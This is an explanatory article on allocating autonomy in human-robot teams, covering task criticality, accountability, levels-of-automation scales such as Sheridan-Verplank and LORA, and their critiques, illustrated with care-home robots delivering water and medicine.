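# Task Criticality and Accountability as a Basis for Allocating Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams

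## Human-robot teams and the question of who does what

A human-robot team is a group of people and robots that share work. Someone has to decide which parts of that work the robot may do without a person's approval. In 2012 and 2014, the psychologists Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers set out one way to decide, which starts with how much harm an error in the task would do (task criticality) and who would have to answer for it (accountability).

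Suppose a care home buys a mobile robot that can carry a glass of water to a resident's room, carry a cup of pills that a nurse has filled, or choose the pills itself by reading the resident's chart and taking the medicines from the cupboard. Most people would probably let it do the first job alone, hesitate at the second and refuse the third. Difficulty for the robot can't be the whole reason, because carrying pills is mechanically no harder than carrying water.

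Robots already do parts of this work, but in the two examples here they do not choose what a patient gets. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026), 30 nurses in a mock ward at the Charité hospital in Berlin tried out a robot that takes drinks and small items to patients' rooms. Its developers kept it to non-clinical jobs. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (August 2026) describes a hospital where staff sort finished infusions by ward, load them into a robot's boxes and enter the destination. The robot then drives a preset route.

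Some nursing home residents have trouble swallowing and need thickened drinks, so a glass of plain water taken to the wrong room could do real harm. In *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake*, a study of drinking in a nursing home in Lleida, Spain, Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues (2026) had staff record whether the texture of each drink was liquid, nectar or pudding.

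### Dividing up a task

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots work, communicate and share space. The care-home machine is a service robot, which means it performs useful tasks for people with partial or full automation. Function allocation is deciding which parts of a task the human does and which the machine does. Engineers were doing this for cockpits and control rooms long before service robots existed.

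An early method of dividing work was to list what people do better and what machines do better, then assign tasks accordingly. Engineers call this a Fitts list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. The machine's column, part of which appears in the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, includes responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly and precisely, and reasoning deductively. Bainbridge (1983) observed that, in practice, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator tends to automate whatever can be automated and leave the operator with the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. In the care home, the robot would take the easy deliveries and leave the nurse to deal with the resident who is asleep, the one who refuses, and the pill that rolled under the bed.

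Handing over one function can also change the functions that stay with people, and the Lleida study is a small example. For a month, staff on all four floors of the home offered the same drinks at the same six times of day. On two randomly chosen floors, a robot took over the reminding, praised residents who had reached 1,500 ml a day, and prompted staff to fill in the records. Residents on those floors drank about 354 ml a day less than the others, after adjustment for how much they drank beforehand and how dependent they were on care. The study covered only 57 residents in one home, and some floors kept paper records while others used a touchscreen, so it is weak evidence that the robot caused the difference. One possible explanation is that a carer can remind a resident to drink while holding out the glass, and the new arrangement separated the reminder from the offer.

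Roboticists divide a task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting. Each part can go to the human, the robot or both. With the Charité robot, a nurse picks the room in a smartphone app and loads the bottles, so the human does most of the planning and some of the acting. The robot senses the corridor, plans the route and drives.

Sense-plan-act has been less successful as a way to build robots. Goodrich and Schultz, in *Autonomy*, a chapter of their online survey of HRI, describe how Brooks, Arkin and others broke with it in the mid-1980s. They built robots from modules that link sensors directly to actions, sometimes with no internal model of the world. Many later robots combine the two approaches, with a lower layer for quick reactions and a higher one for slower reasoning. The choice of architecture matters less for function allocation, because a nurse and a robot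 can divide up the sensing, planning and acting in a delivery however the robot's software is organized.

Teleoperation is at one end of the range of possible divisions of work. A human makes the decisions and directly controls the robot from a distance. Sheridan (1989) described teleoperation as extending a person's ability to sense and manipulate through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators.

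### What changes when the machine moves

Much of what researchers know about sharing work with machines comes from fixed automation, such as an airliner's autopilot. Like a robot, an autopilot senses and acts, and its errors can kill hundreds of people. But it works in an orderly setting. Trained pilots operate it, air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away, and passengers never touch it.

In a care-home corridor, how critical a robot's errand is and how dangerous its journey is are separate matters. A robot carrying a glass of water can make a mistake about the water, or it can run into a bystander. The Charité robot is 175 cm tall and weighs 133 kg, and its developers capped its speed at 1.4 km/h. The hospital robot that carries infusions moves at up to 2 metres a second, about five times as fast. When the Charité robot meets an obstacle, it slows down and tries to go round, and if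 it can't, it stops and waits. Stopping makes the journey safer, an option that an aircraft in flight doesn't have, but a 133 kg robot stopped in a doorway is a nuisance and, in a fire, a hazard.

Physical contact with a person adds decisions that task descriptions tend to leave out. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, a robot brought water to people in ways that suited their needs. For one participant with paralysis, it had to hold the bottle still until the participant gripped it, and it let go when the participant said thank you. When to let go is a small decision that someone who writes the task down as "deliver water" may not notice.

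The participants and their preparation also differed. Staff in Lleida had about an hour of training on the robot. The residents, whose average age was 85, received information about the study and then lived alongside the robot. At the Charité, everyone had structured instruction and hands-on practice before the test, and the nurses took turns playing the patients. The nurses liked the robot a good deal (their median score for intention to use it was 224.5 out of 300), but their reactions are poor evidence of what a confused resident would do when the robot rang its bell at the door.

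*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez et al., 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams. It lists spatial coordination, physical safety and real-time adaptation as the complications that a physical robot adds. Many of the studies did not involve these complications, since games make up a substantial share of the literature. Results from screen-based studies may carry over to teams with physical robots, but researchers need to check whether they do.

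### The ten-point scale

The best-known tool for describing how work is divided between human and machine came from research on underwater robots. In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and remotely operated vehicles were clumsy. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how to add computer control to these vehicles. Full autonomy was not yet possible, so they worked out options between it and manual control, including supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it. They also wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

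Their answer was a scale of ten levels. Most later writers rely on a condensed version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). For the robot that chooses pills, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | At the medicine cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | The nurse reads the chart and takes out the pills |
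| 2 | Offers every option | The robot lists all the medicines in stock |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three that fit the chart |
| 4 | Suggests one | It names one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | It fills the cup after the nurse presses "yes" |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | It fills the cup unless the nurse presses "no" within a minute |
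| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It fills the cup and reports what it chose |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | It reports if the nurse asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It reports if its software rates the choice as worth a report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It fills the cup, and the nurse has no say |

The step from level 5 to level 6 may be the largest on the scale, though it looks small. If the nurse is too busy to respond, the robot withholds the pill at level 5 but gives it at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mainly in whether and when the nurse finds out what the robot did. That information is very useful while the pill is still in the cup, but of little use once the resident has swallowed it.

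Sheridan and Verplank never intended their scale as guidance on how to design a system, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and critics have faulted it for giving none. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original 1978 table and found it richer than the list usually copied from it. The table filled three pages and set the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows to show which depended on which. Its title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs and whole teams. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

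Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. Levels 2 and 3 are one example. If the robot filters the options and the nurse has no other way of knowing what they were, the robot has already made most of the choice before the nurse decides. They also ask whether starting an action counts for more than telling someone about it, and answer that this probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the information is. This means the level numbers can't be interpreted without knowing the task.

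Goodrich and Schultz repeat a related warning from Miller and Parasuraman that such a scale works best on one subtask at a time, and that a single number for a whole job is an average. For example, a single average for carrying water and choosing pills would not be useful.

Parasuraman and his co-authors dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

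- Information acquisition: the robot scans the resident's wristband and reads the chart.
- Information analysis: it works out that two medicines clash, or that the resident has already had the morning dose.
- Decision selection: it settles on a pill.
- Action implementation: it puts the pill in the cup and takes it to the room.

The first two stages correspond roughly to sensing, the third to planning and the fourth to acting. Beer, Fisk and Rogers returned to sense, plan and act for LORA, their ten-level taxonomy of robot autonomy. With the stages separated, a home does not have to permit or forbid "choosing pills" as a whole. It could let the robot read charts and flag clashes by itself, limit it to suggestions at the third stage, and let it deliver the pills once a nurse has agreed. The 2000 paper also gives criteria for picking the level at each stage, with the effect on human performance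 first among them.

The stages still depend on one another after they are divided, however. A nurse who approves the robot's suggestion based on the robot's own analysis is checking less than it appears. Johnson and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that the four stages show how the functions differ but not how they depend on one another.

### Tools and team-mates

They think this dependence separates a team-mate from a tool. A patient hoist is a tool because the carer operates it and it does the same thing whatever else is going on in the room, whereas team-mates adjust to each other. Some of their dependence is hard, meaning that one can't proceed without the other. For example, the robot can't deliver bottles that nobody has loaded. Some of it is soft, meaning that the job would get done without the help, but less well. Telling a team-mate that you're running late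 or warning them to watch the step is support of this kind. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft support distinguishes great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation and give no figures.

By this standard the Charité robot is somewhere in the middle. It rings on arrival, repeats a message on request and reports the outcome in the app, but it can't notice that the nurse is having a bad morning and leave the drinks round until later. Goodrich and Schultz think that collaboration between equals may be harder to build than full autonomy, because the robot must be able to act entirely alone at the right moments and interact with people the rest of the time. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that designs should help humans and robots coordinate over time, whereas older approaches only divided functions between them. They also want people to see AI as a team-mate rather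 than a tool.

Calling a robot a "team-mate" fairly describes how the work fits together, but the word needs care because it leaves open who is responsible for the result. A human colleague who brings a resident the wrong pills can explain what happened, apologise, retrain or lose the job, while a robot can do none of this in a way that would satisfy the resident's family.

The care home still has to find out three things about each job before it decides what the robot may do alone: how bad an error would be, who would answer for it, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The wrong drink usually means a second trip to the kitchen, while the wrong heart medicine can kill, but the wrong drink is much more serious for a resident who can't swallow thin liquids. If a nurse fills the cup correctly and the robot takes it to the wrong room, the nurse, the home and the manufacturer can each blame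 the other two. Staff soon learn the habits of a robot that drives the same route every day. A robot that works out for itself what a resident needs may do something it has never done before, and the nurse who might have stopped it will have had no reason to be watching.

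## What robot autonomy is and how its levels are defined

Beer, Fisk and Rogers defined robot autonomy in 2014 as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan from what it senses, and act on that environment to reach a task-specific goal without external control. Either a person or the robot can set the goal. A care home that considers only part of this definition can easily overestimate its robot's autonomy.

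The phrase "the extent to which" makes autonomy a matter of degree across sensing, planning and acting together. A conveyor belt that carries dirty plates to the kitchen runs for hours without help, but it can't sense or plan, so it has almost no autonomy. The hospital robot that carries infusions senses and acts for itself, but people planned its route in advance.

The task is probably the most important part of a definition of robot autonomy. On a flat floor, a robot vacuum can detect furniture, plan a route and clean the room without help. On a staircase, someone has to carry the same machine from step to step. Its hardware and software are the same in both places, so a level of autonomy describes how a robot performs a particular task in a particular environment. If a manufacturer advertises a care robot as "fully autonomous", a care home still needs to know which tasks the robot can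 do on its own, and in what conditions.

Some definitions of autonomy leave out the task. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, uses a more general definition from the same authors: how far a robot can "carry out its own operations and processes without external control". This definition is useful for comparing robots across workplaces, but a robot vacuum could satisfy it by circling one spot all night without cleaning the rest of the floor.

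A robot can take orders and still be autonomous, because its goal may come from a person. The Charité robot gets its destination from a nurse's phone but can still be highly autonomous at driving there. The definition therefore covers both a robot that a carer has told to bring water and one that decides for itself that a resident looks thirsty, a difference most families would want to know about.

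The external control can also come from another robot. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), participants played the parts of household robots. When two robots did a job together, one usually led and the other followed as if the leader were teleoperating it. Because another robot controls it, the follower has little autonomy under the 2014 definition, even if it has no human operator.

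### The ten levels of LORA

LORA has ten levels, which differ in how sensing, planning and acting are divided between human and robot. The last column of the table below applies each level to a drinks round in the care home.

| Level | Who senses | Who plans | Who acts | The drinks round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Human | Human | Human | A carer takes the drinks round |
| 2. Teleoperation | Human, through the robot's sensors | Human | Human and robot | A carer steers the robot with a joystick and a camera |
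| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Human and robot | Human | Human and robot | The carer steers, but the robot swerves by itself to miss a chair |
| 4. Batch processing | Human and robot | Human | Robot | The carer sets the rooms and their order, and the robot carries out the list |
| 5. Decision support | Human and robot | Human and robot | Robot | The robot proposes several rounds, and the carer picks one |
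| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Human and robot | Human and robot | Robot | The robot plans and does the round, and the carer steps in if it struggles |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Human and robot | Human and robot | Robot | The robot does the round and calls the carer if it struggles |
| 8. Executive control | Robot | Human and robot | Robot | The carer says "water to room 12", and the robot works out the rest |
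| 9. Supervisory control | Human and robot | Robot | Robot | The robot does everything while the carer watches and can override it |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot does the round with nobody watching |

Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries for sensing, planning and acting, but differ in who takes the initiative. At level 5, nothing happens until the carer chooses. At level 6 the carer has to notice a problem, and at level 7 the robot does. This difference matters on a ward because a level 7 robot that doesn't detect that it has the wrong room won't call anyone.

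A higher level of autonomy can also require more human attention. At level 9 the robot takes over the rest of the planning, but the human has to resume watching, which level 8 does not require. A carer at level 8 can give one order and leave, while a carer at level 9 watches a screen for the whole round. Level 9 therefore takes more of the carer's time, so a shift costs more to staff.

A robot can also operate at several levels within the same hour. The Charité robot is at about level 8 while it drives to a room and at level 1 while a nurse loads the bottles. Similarly, participants in *Towards Natural Language Environment* mostly chose full autonomy for household jobs that needed little strength or thought, and some switched to partial autonomy as the demands rose. Throwing out rubbish took about as much physical ability as tidying toys, but sometimes only a person could decide whether an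 object was rubbish. Because people played the robots, this is evidence of how people think the work should be done, not of what robots can do. The review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, which covers robots that help people mainly through social contact, also considers autonomy function by function, examining which kinds of sensing and action designers usually automate and which they leave to people.

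Many researchers use fewer levels. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that put large language models into robots, sorts the studies into teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. Its teleoperation group includes a set-up in which a language model wrote the robot's replies and an experimenter approved them before the robot spoke. Readers can't tell from the label "teleoperation" that the model wrote the replies. In LORA's terms, the set-up looks more like decision support, because the software does much of the planning and the human accepts or rejects the result.

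### Five questions for a designer

LORA is one part of a larger framework, which Beer, Fisk and Rogers set out as five guidelines. Each takes the form of a question:

1. What task is the robot to perform?
2. Which aspects of the task should it perform?
3. To what extent can it perform them?
4. What level of autonomy does that amount to?
5. How might that level affect the interaction between people and the robot?

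Under the guidelines, designers decide what a robot should do before they assess what it can do. A care home would first decide whether choosing pills is a nurse's job, and only then test how well the robot reads a chart. If it began with the third question, it would find out what the robot could do and then look for reasons to allow it. Designers consider criticality and accountability, as properties of the task, when they decide what the robot should do. They determine the level of autonomy in the fourth step, and it describes decisions they have mostly made already.

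The fifth question includes whether staff accept the robot, how far they trust it and how well they know what it is doing. Depending on the answers, the designer may have to start again. For example, if nurses stop looking at the robot altogether when it operates at level 7, the home may want to give them back some of the planning.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers call their framework a guide and not a method. It has no formula for turning a task rating into a level, so two careful designers could follow it and choose different levels. A home can use it to structure a meeting, but would be wrong to cite it afterwards as proof that level 7 was safe.

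### Putting a number on it

Engineers have also tried to measure autonomy directly. The simplest measure is the percentage of task time in which nobody intervenes. Suppose a nurse takes one minute to load the robot, the robot drives for eight minutes, and the nurse takes another minute to hand over the drinks. The robot has worked alone for eight of the ten minutes, or 80%. If the resident moves to a room twice as far away, the same robot scores 89%. Halving the robot's speed over the original distance would have the same effect. The percentage also rises while the robot is stuck behind a laundry cart, until someone comes to free it.

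Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It is useful for planning work, since a nurse who can ignore a robot for twenty minutes can spend that time on something else. But it varies with the surroundings (the same corridor would give different figures at 3 a.m. and at lunchtime) and with what the designer counts as acceptable. It also accounts poorly for rare, serious errors, because a robot that chose the right pills for three weeks and then chose a fatal one would have had a long neglect time until that error.

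A designer can instead calculate the share of subtasks that the robot completes by itself. The result depends on how the task is divided. If a delivery consists of loading the bottles, choosing the room and driving there, the Charité robot does one subtask in three. If driving counts as four subtasks (leaving the dock, following the corridor, passing obstacles and stopping at the door), it does four in six. The calculation also gives stopping at the door the same weight as choosing the room, although only the choice of room determines who gets the drink.

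A working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that rates a robot's independence from people, the difficulty of its mission and the difficulty of its environment. A robot that crosses a crowded day room alone therefore rates higher than one that crosses an empty hall alone. The drawback is that someone has to judge how difficult a day room is and how much weight to give that rating relative to the other two.

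### Less interaction, or richer interaction

Under both neglect time and ALFUS's rating of independence, more contact with a human means less autonomy. Other HRI researchers hold nearly the opposite view, that a robot needs more autonomy to interact with people well. For example, a robot that has to wait for an operator to type each reply can't converse well.

*Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* accepts that autonomy can reduce the need for interaction, since workers can leave a more autonomous robot alone for longer and give it orders at intervals. It also accepts that social interaction requires more autonomy, since a robot that talks and responds to people's emotions has to perceive its social surroundings and react to them independently. These views conflict only if "interaction" means the same thing in both. Usually, the first refers to commands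 from an operator and the second to exchanges with anyone nearby. For example, a good drinks robot would need few commands from a nurse but might spend ten minutes persuading a resident to take a sip.

Someone still has to notice when the robot's attempts to persuade the resident go wrong. A manager can tell from a low count of commands that the nurse isn't steering the robot, but not whether the nurse knows what it is telling the resident.

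### Six things that researchers mean by autonomy

Studies of trust have a similar problem. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, cite one study in which people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy and another in which they trusted it less. They suggest that both results can be right. The first study seems to have measured how little humans intervened, and the second how capable the robot's mind appeared.

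Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 full papers from four leading HRI journals and conferences, up to July 2023, to see how common such mixtures are. In 238 papers, autonomy was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 defined autonomy, 98 of them explicitly and the rest by implication. Of these 235, 178 used what they call an operational definition, which is the extent to which the human operator stays uninvolved while the robot runs. They then combined the papers' definitions with ideas about human autonomy from philosophy, psychology and other fields, and arrived at six forms of autonomy.

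| Form | What it is a degree of | Papers | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | The human operator staying out while the robot runs | 178 | Nobody steers the robot |
| Shared | Human and robot both working intentionally on the task | 49 | A carer guides the arm while the robot keeps the glass level |
| Cognitive | The robot reasoning, deciding or learning | 34 | It works out that two medicines clash |
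| Non-deterministic | Behaviour that nobody specified before the start | 18 | It picks its own route |
| Physical | The robot taking physical action | 4 | It leaves the ward and recharges itself |
| Intentional | The robot working towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 | It heads for room 12 again after a detour |

The counts add up to more than 235 because some papers used several forms. Researchers in the field clearly use the operational, shared and cognitive senses, but support for intentional autonomy comes from only three of the papers and from philosophy. Four researchers agreed on the categories using 40 of the papers, and one person then classified most of the rest, so the smaller counts could easily be off by a few. Errors of that size would not change the main result, which is that about three-quarters of the papers with a definition used the operational one.

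Kim and colleagues object most to the assumption that human and robot involvement add up to 100%, so that a human who does 90% of the work leaves 10% for the robot. One of their counterexamples is a robot that wanders about a building at random. Both kinds of involvement are close to zero, because no human controls the robot and it isn't pursuing a goal. The other is a swarm of drones, where the operator and the drones are both busy. They therefore use two axes, one for how little the human is involved and one for how far the robot works towards a goal. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm are both low on the first axis and differ only on the second.

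The 100% assumption suggests that a care home can get more supervision only by giving the robot less work. With two axes, a nurse and a robot could both check the resident's wristband. This would take more time, but without reducing the robot's work.

The zero-sum objection fits the time-based measure much better than it fits LORA. If nobody intervenes for 80% of the time, somebody intervenes for the other 20%. Kim and colleagues also list LORA and ALFUS as zero-sum, but the human and the robot share at least one of sensing, planning and acting at eight of LORA's ten levels, and ALFUS also rates the mission and the environment. LORA does put all these combinations on a single scale, as though each step up took something from the human, but levels 8 and 9 don't follow that rule.

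The second axis also has difficulties. Kim and colleagues count a robot as working towards a goal only if it has some internal representation of that goal. Robots like those Brooks built, which link sensors directly to actions, might score close to zero even though they can cross a room perfectly well. Kim and colleagues also admit that nobody knows quite how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, the form closest to unpredictability.

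### Whether levels are any use

Researchers who study automation more broadly have gone further and questioned whether levels should be used at all. David Kaber, an engineer who had drawn up a taxonomy of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on the subject. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he noted included that some levels should never be used, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. The criticism about responsibility also applies to LORA. At level 7 the robot is supposed to call for help when it struggles, but a family can't tell from the level who is responsible if it doesn't call.

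Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposes fixing levels of autonomy by adding detail about how each level affects people's performance, workload and awareness, both when things go normally and when they don't. With enough of this detail, a designer could look up a level and know what to expect from a nurse working with the robot.

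Christopher Miller thought this order was backwards, because researchers would need good models of how people and automation interact before they knew which differences a scale could safely ignore. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, he had earlier described a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between humans and automation. The label helps only if the relationships are similar in the ways that matter. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) summarises his reply to Kaber as the view that levels try to reduce a space of many dimensions to fewer. Miller's example was an ordinary e-mail filter, which handles messages and interacts with their reader in too many different ways to have a single level.

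Endsley defended levels, but as one choice among several. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents a design scheme in which the designer sets a level for each function, from fully manual through various kinds of aid to full autonomy, and the level can shift over time as needs change. The model also includes the interface and the operator's attention. This is quite different from giving a whole robot a single number, so Endsley and Miller disagree less than their positions for and against levels suggest.

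The camps disagree about whether the level of automation predicts how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that appeared to show it does. Only four of the 18 had used participants who weren't students, and in one of those four, military staff did tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved in one of the five studies, got worse in another and showed no trend in the other three. Five small studies can't prove that levels have no effect on skilled people, but they do show that a care home has little reason to expect results from students with a few hours' training to hold for experienced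 nurses.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report anecdotes from practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines began with strict definitions of levels for their pilots. They found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from low to high, so the airlines let pilots pick whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop for drilling engineers, the speaker asked whether anyone there was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes.

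Sheridan, who introduced levels of automation with Verplank, replied to Kaber that a science of function allocation might be unachievable, and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. By 2019 Kaber was recommending levels mainly for listing feasible divisions of work early in a design, and other methods for later stages. One of these is coactive design, which starts from how the human and the machine depend on each other. This approach seems about right for a care home. The home can quickly tell a supplier what it has in mind by specifying "level 5 for choosing, level 8 for carrying", but that description is a poor basis for predicting whether a tired nurse will catch a mistake.

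### Patterns and requirements in place of a number

Recent proposals describe autonomy in more detail than a single number allows. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy on four linked dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. A robot could then rate high on movement and low on authority, instead of receiving an average of the two.

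Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, built on an eight-level autonomy scale from NASA in *Designing by Degree* (2026). They named each level, from "human" to "mission delegation", and marked whether the human is in the loop (actively involved), on the loop (monitoring and able to intervene) or out of it. They then used the levels to write team design patterns, which are reusable templates that set out who does what in a recurring situation, what each side needs in order to do it, and what could go wrong.

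Van Tuijn and colleagues used a fleet of uncrewed naval boats as their test case. Two naval experts tried two interfaces. In one, the automation proposed tasks and a human chose among them. In the other, the human gave goals and the automation chose and carried out the tasks. Neither interface was clearly better in every situation, so the researchers designed a mixed pattern, and two more experts evaluated it. In this pattern, the automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself and proposes ranked actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres alone but needs a human to approve critical ones. Four experts are enough to show that the pattern makes sense to naval people, but not that it works at sea, and the researchers call the detailed interaction design a concept. They also list its likely faults, including confusion about who is in control and too much reliance on the automation's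 interpretation of events.

In the detailed design, "approve" means that the boat carries out a critical action after the human explicitly agrees or a visible countdown runs out. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so silence can count as approval. Designers can lock critical tasks to this mode so that nobody switches them to full automation during a mission, but the countdown still applies. A care home using the same design for giving out pills would have to require explicit approval.

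Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, leave types of autonomy aside and start from what engineers write down when they specify a system. They collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers and sorted them into six categories with 21 subcategories. The categories are easier to follow with the pill robot in mind:

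- Information sharing and awareness: the robot shows where it is and whether it is working.
- Control and coordination: the nurse sets its level of automation and authorises a restart after a failure.
- Communication and decision support: it suggests a medicine, explains why, and reports when it has too little data to suggest one.
- Safety and risk mitigation: it goes into a safe mode if it fails.
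- Team performance monitoring: the system detects that the nurse is tired, or that the robot is getting worse at reading labels.
- Team capabilities and authority: its sensors are accurate enough for the job, and a human can always override it.

In this scheme, the level of automation is now one setting in one category. To test the scheme, Mavridou and colleagues gathered another 448 requirements from 19 sources and classified 412 of them, or 92%. Five specialists assessed whether the categories were clear. This is decent evidence that the scheme covers the requirements engineers already write, but it can't show which ones they overlook. Mavridou and colleagues found no case studies with ethical requirements, for example. A home that used the taxonomy as a checklist would include its status display and override button, but it would have to add its own requirement for who explains a wrong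 pill to the family.

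## What makes a task critical and how criticality is graded

Later papers on human-robot interaction take their definition of task criticality from two taxonomies by the computer scientists Holly Yanco and Jill Drury. *A Taxonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* defined it in 2002 as the importance of getting a task done correctly "in terms of its negative effects should problems occur". Yanco and Drury graded criticality as high, medium or low. Urban search and rescue was high, a hospital delivery robot was medium, and robot soccer was low, because a team that fails only loses the game.

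They also admitted that the measure is "highly subjective", and tried to limit this by defining a critical task as one where a failure affects a human life. A robotic wheelchair that misses a downward staircase could kill its user, while a malfunctioning Furby, an electronic toy, endangers nobody. The hospital delivery robot is harder to grade. It might carry both laboratory samples and meals, and a late sample could harm a patient while a late meal probably wouldn't, so "medium" doesn't describe either errand well.

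Yanco and Drury (2004), in *Classifying Human-Robot Interaction*, kept the definition and added a category for the task itself, which they wanted people to name only "at a high level", for example as "delivery robot". At that level, a robot delivering water would get the same grade as one delivering pills. They graded search and rescue as high partly because the disaster site is dangerous for the robot's user, which is a good reason to send a robot but isn't a harm that the robot's error would cause. Their other reason fits the definition better: the robot has to find survivors quickly without damaging the building or hurting someone trapped inside.

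In *Does the appearance of a robot influence people's perception of task criticality?*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues showed how subjective the grade is by asking 84 people to grade 18 jobs for a home robot. They agreed most on booking a doctor's appointment for a blood test, which 74% graded as high. For carrying appetizers to guests, the most common grade was also high, but only 45% chose it. When the job was reading aloud a recipe for a six-month-old baby's drink, 58% graded it as high, but when the recipe was for dinner, 60% graded it as low.

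Survey participants also counted harms that didn't threaten anyone's life, such as broken champagne flutes and a late arrival at a job interview. Better measurement would not settle a disagreement about which losses matter. A care home has to decide whether a resident's embarrassment counts, and it should probably ask the residents. The participants were university staff and students and social media users, who imagined the robot from a picture.

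Chanseau and colleagues concluded that criticality is the importance of a task being done safely, correctly and with attention to detail. This seems less useful than the older definition, since ironing takes attention to detail but does little harm if done badly. They also found that the choice of picture made little difference to the grades. Only two of the 18 jobs showed a statistically significant effect, and chance alone would produce about one. This mildly supports treating criticality as a property of the task rather than the robot.

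### Complexity, urgency, likelihood and surroundings

Criticality differs from complexity and other qualities that make a job seem serious, though people easily confuse them. Folding a fitted sheet is very hard for a robot, but the worst result is a badly folded sheet. Switching off a wall socket is simple, but it could kill a resident whose oxygen machine is plugged into it. In the survey, people rated difficulty at 3.5 out of 5 as a factor in criticality, compared with 4.6 for safety. The criticality grade they gave a job had no measurable relation to whether they saw it as physical or mental.

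Urgency and criticality overlap only when lateness is the dangerous error, as with the laboratory sample. Delivering soup is urgent because it has to reach the table within minutes, but cold soup harms hardly anybody. Correcting an allergy on a resident's chart is critical because a mistake could be fatal, yet the correction can wait until Friday if no new prescription is due before then.

Criticality is the harm an error would cause, however likely the error is. Engineers combine that severity with likelihood and call the result risk. A robot that doesn't ring its bell on one visit in five fails often but harmlessly. Choosing heart medicine is just as critical for a robot that errs once in 100,000 choices as for one that errs once in a hundred. A supplier can therefore use good reliability figures to argue that the risk is low, but not that the task isn't critical.

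Difficult surroundings don't make a task critical either. A day room full of wheelchairs and trailing blankets is hard to cross, but a robot that gets stuck there with an empty tray does no harm. The medicine room is quiet, well lit and the same every day, but a robot could make its worst mistake there. Surroundings can still change how much harm an error does, which makes it harder to say exactly what a grade describes.

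### What the grade belongs to

Grading the criticality of a robot's action requires knowing where the robot is and who is near it. A robot that veers 20 cm to the left in an office might scuff a desk, but the same motor command in the unstable rubble of a collapsed building may bring a slab down on a survivor.

A single grade for a whole task can hide differences in criticality between its parts. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers considered a robot's errors in judging obstacles while driving much less critical than errors in deciding what medicine a patient should take. They thought this might explain why older adults in a survey wanted humans to decide on their medicines but were less concerned about who delivered them.

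The comparison holds for most corridors, but delivery also includes a dangerous step. If the robot gives room 12's pills to the resident in room 14, she takes the wrong medicine, just as she would if the robot had chosen the wrong pills. Carrying pills involves three subtasks: driving, recognising the resident and handing over the cup. Recognising the resident is about as critical as choosing the pills.

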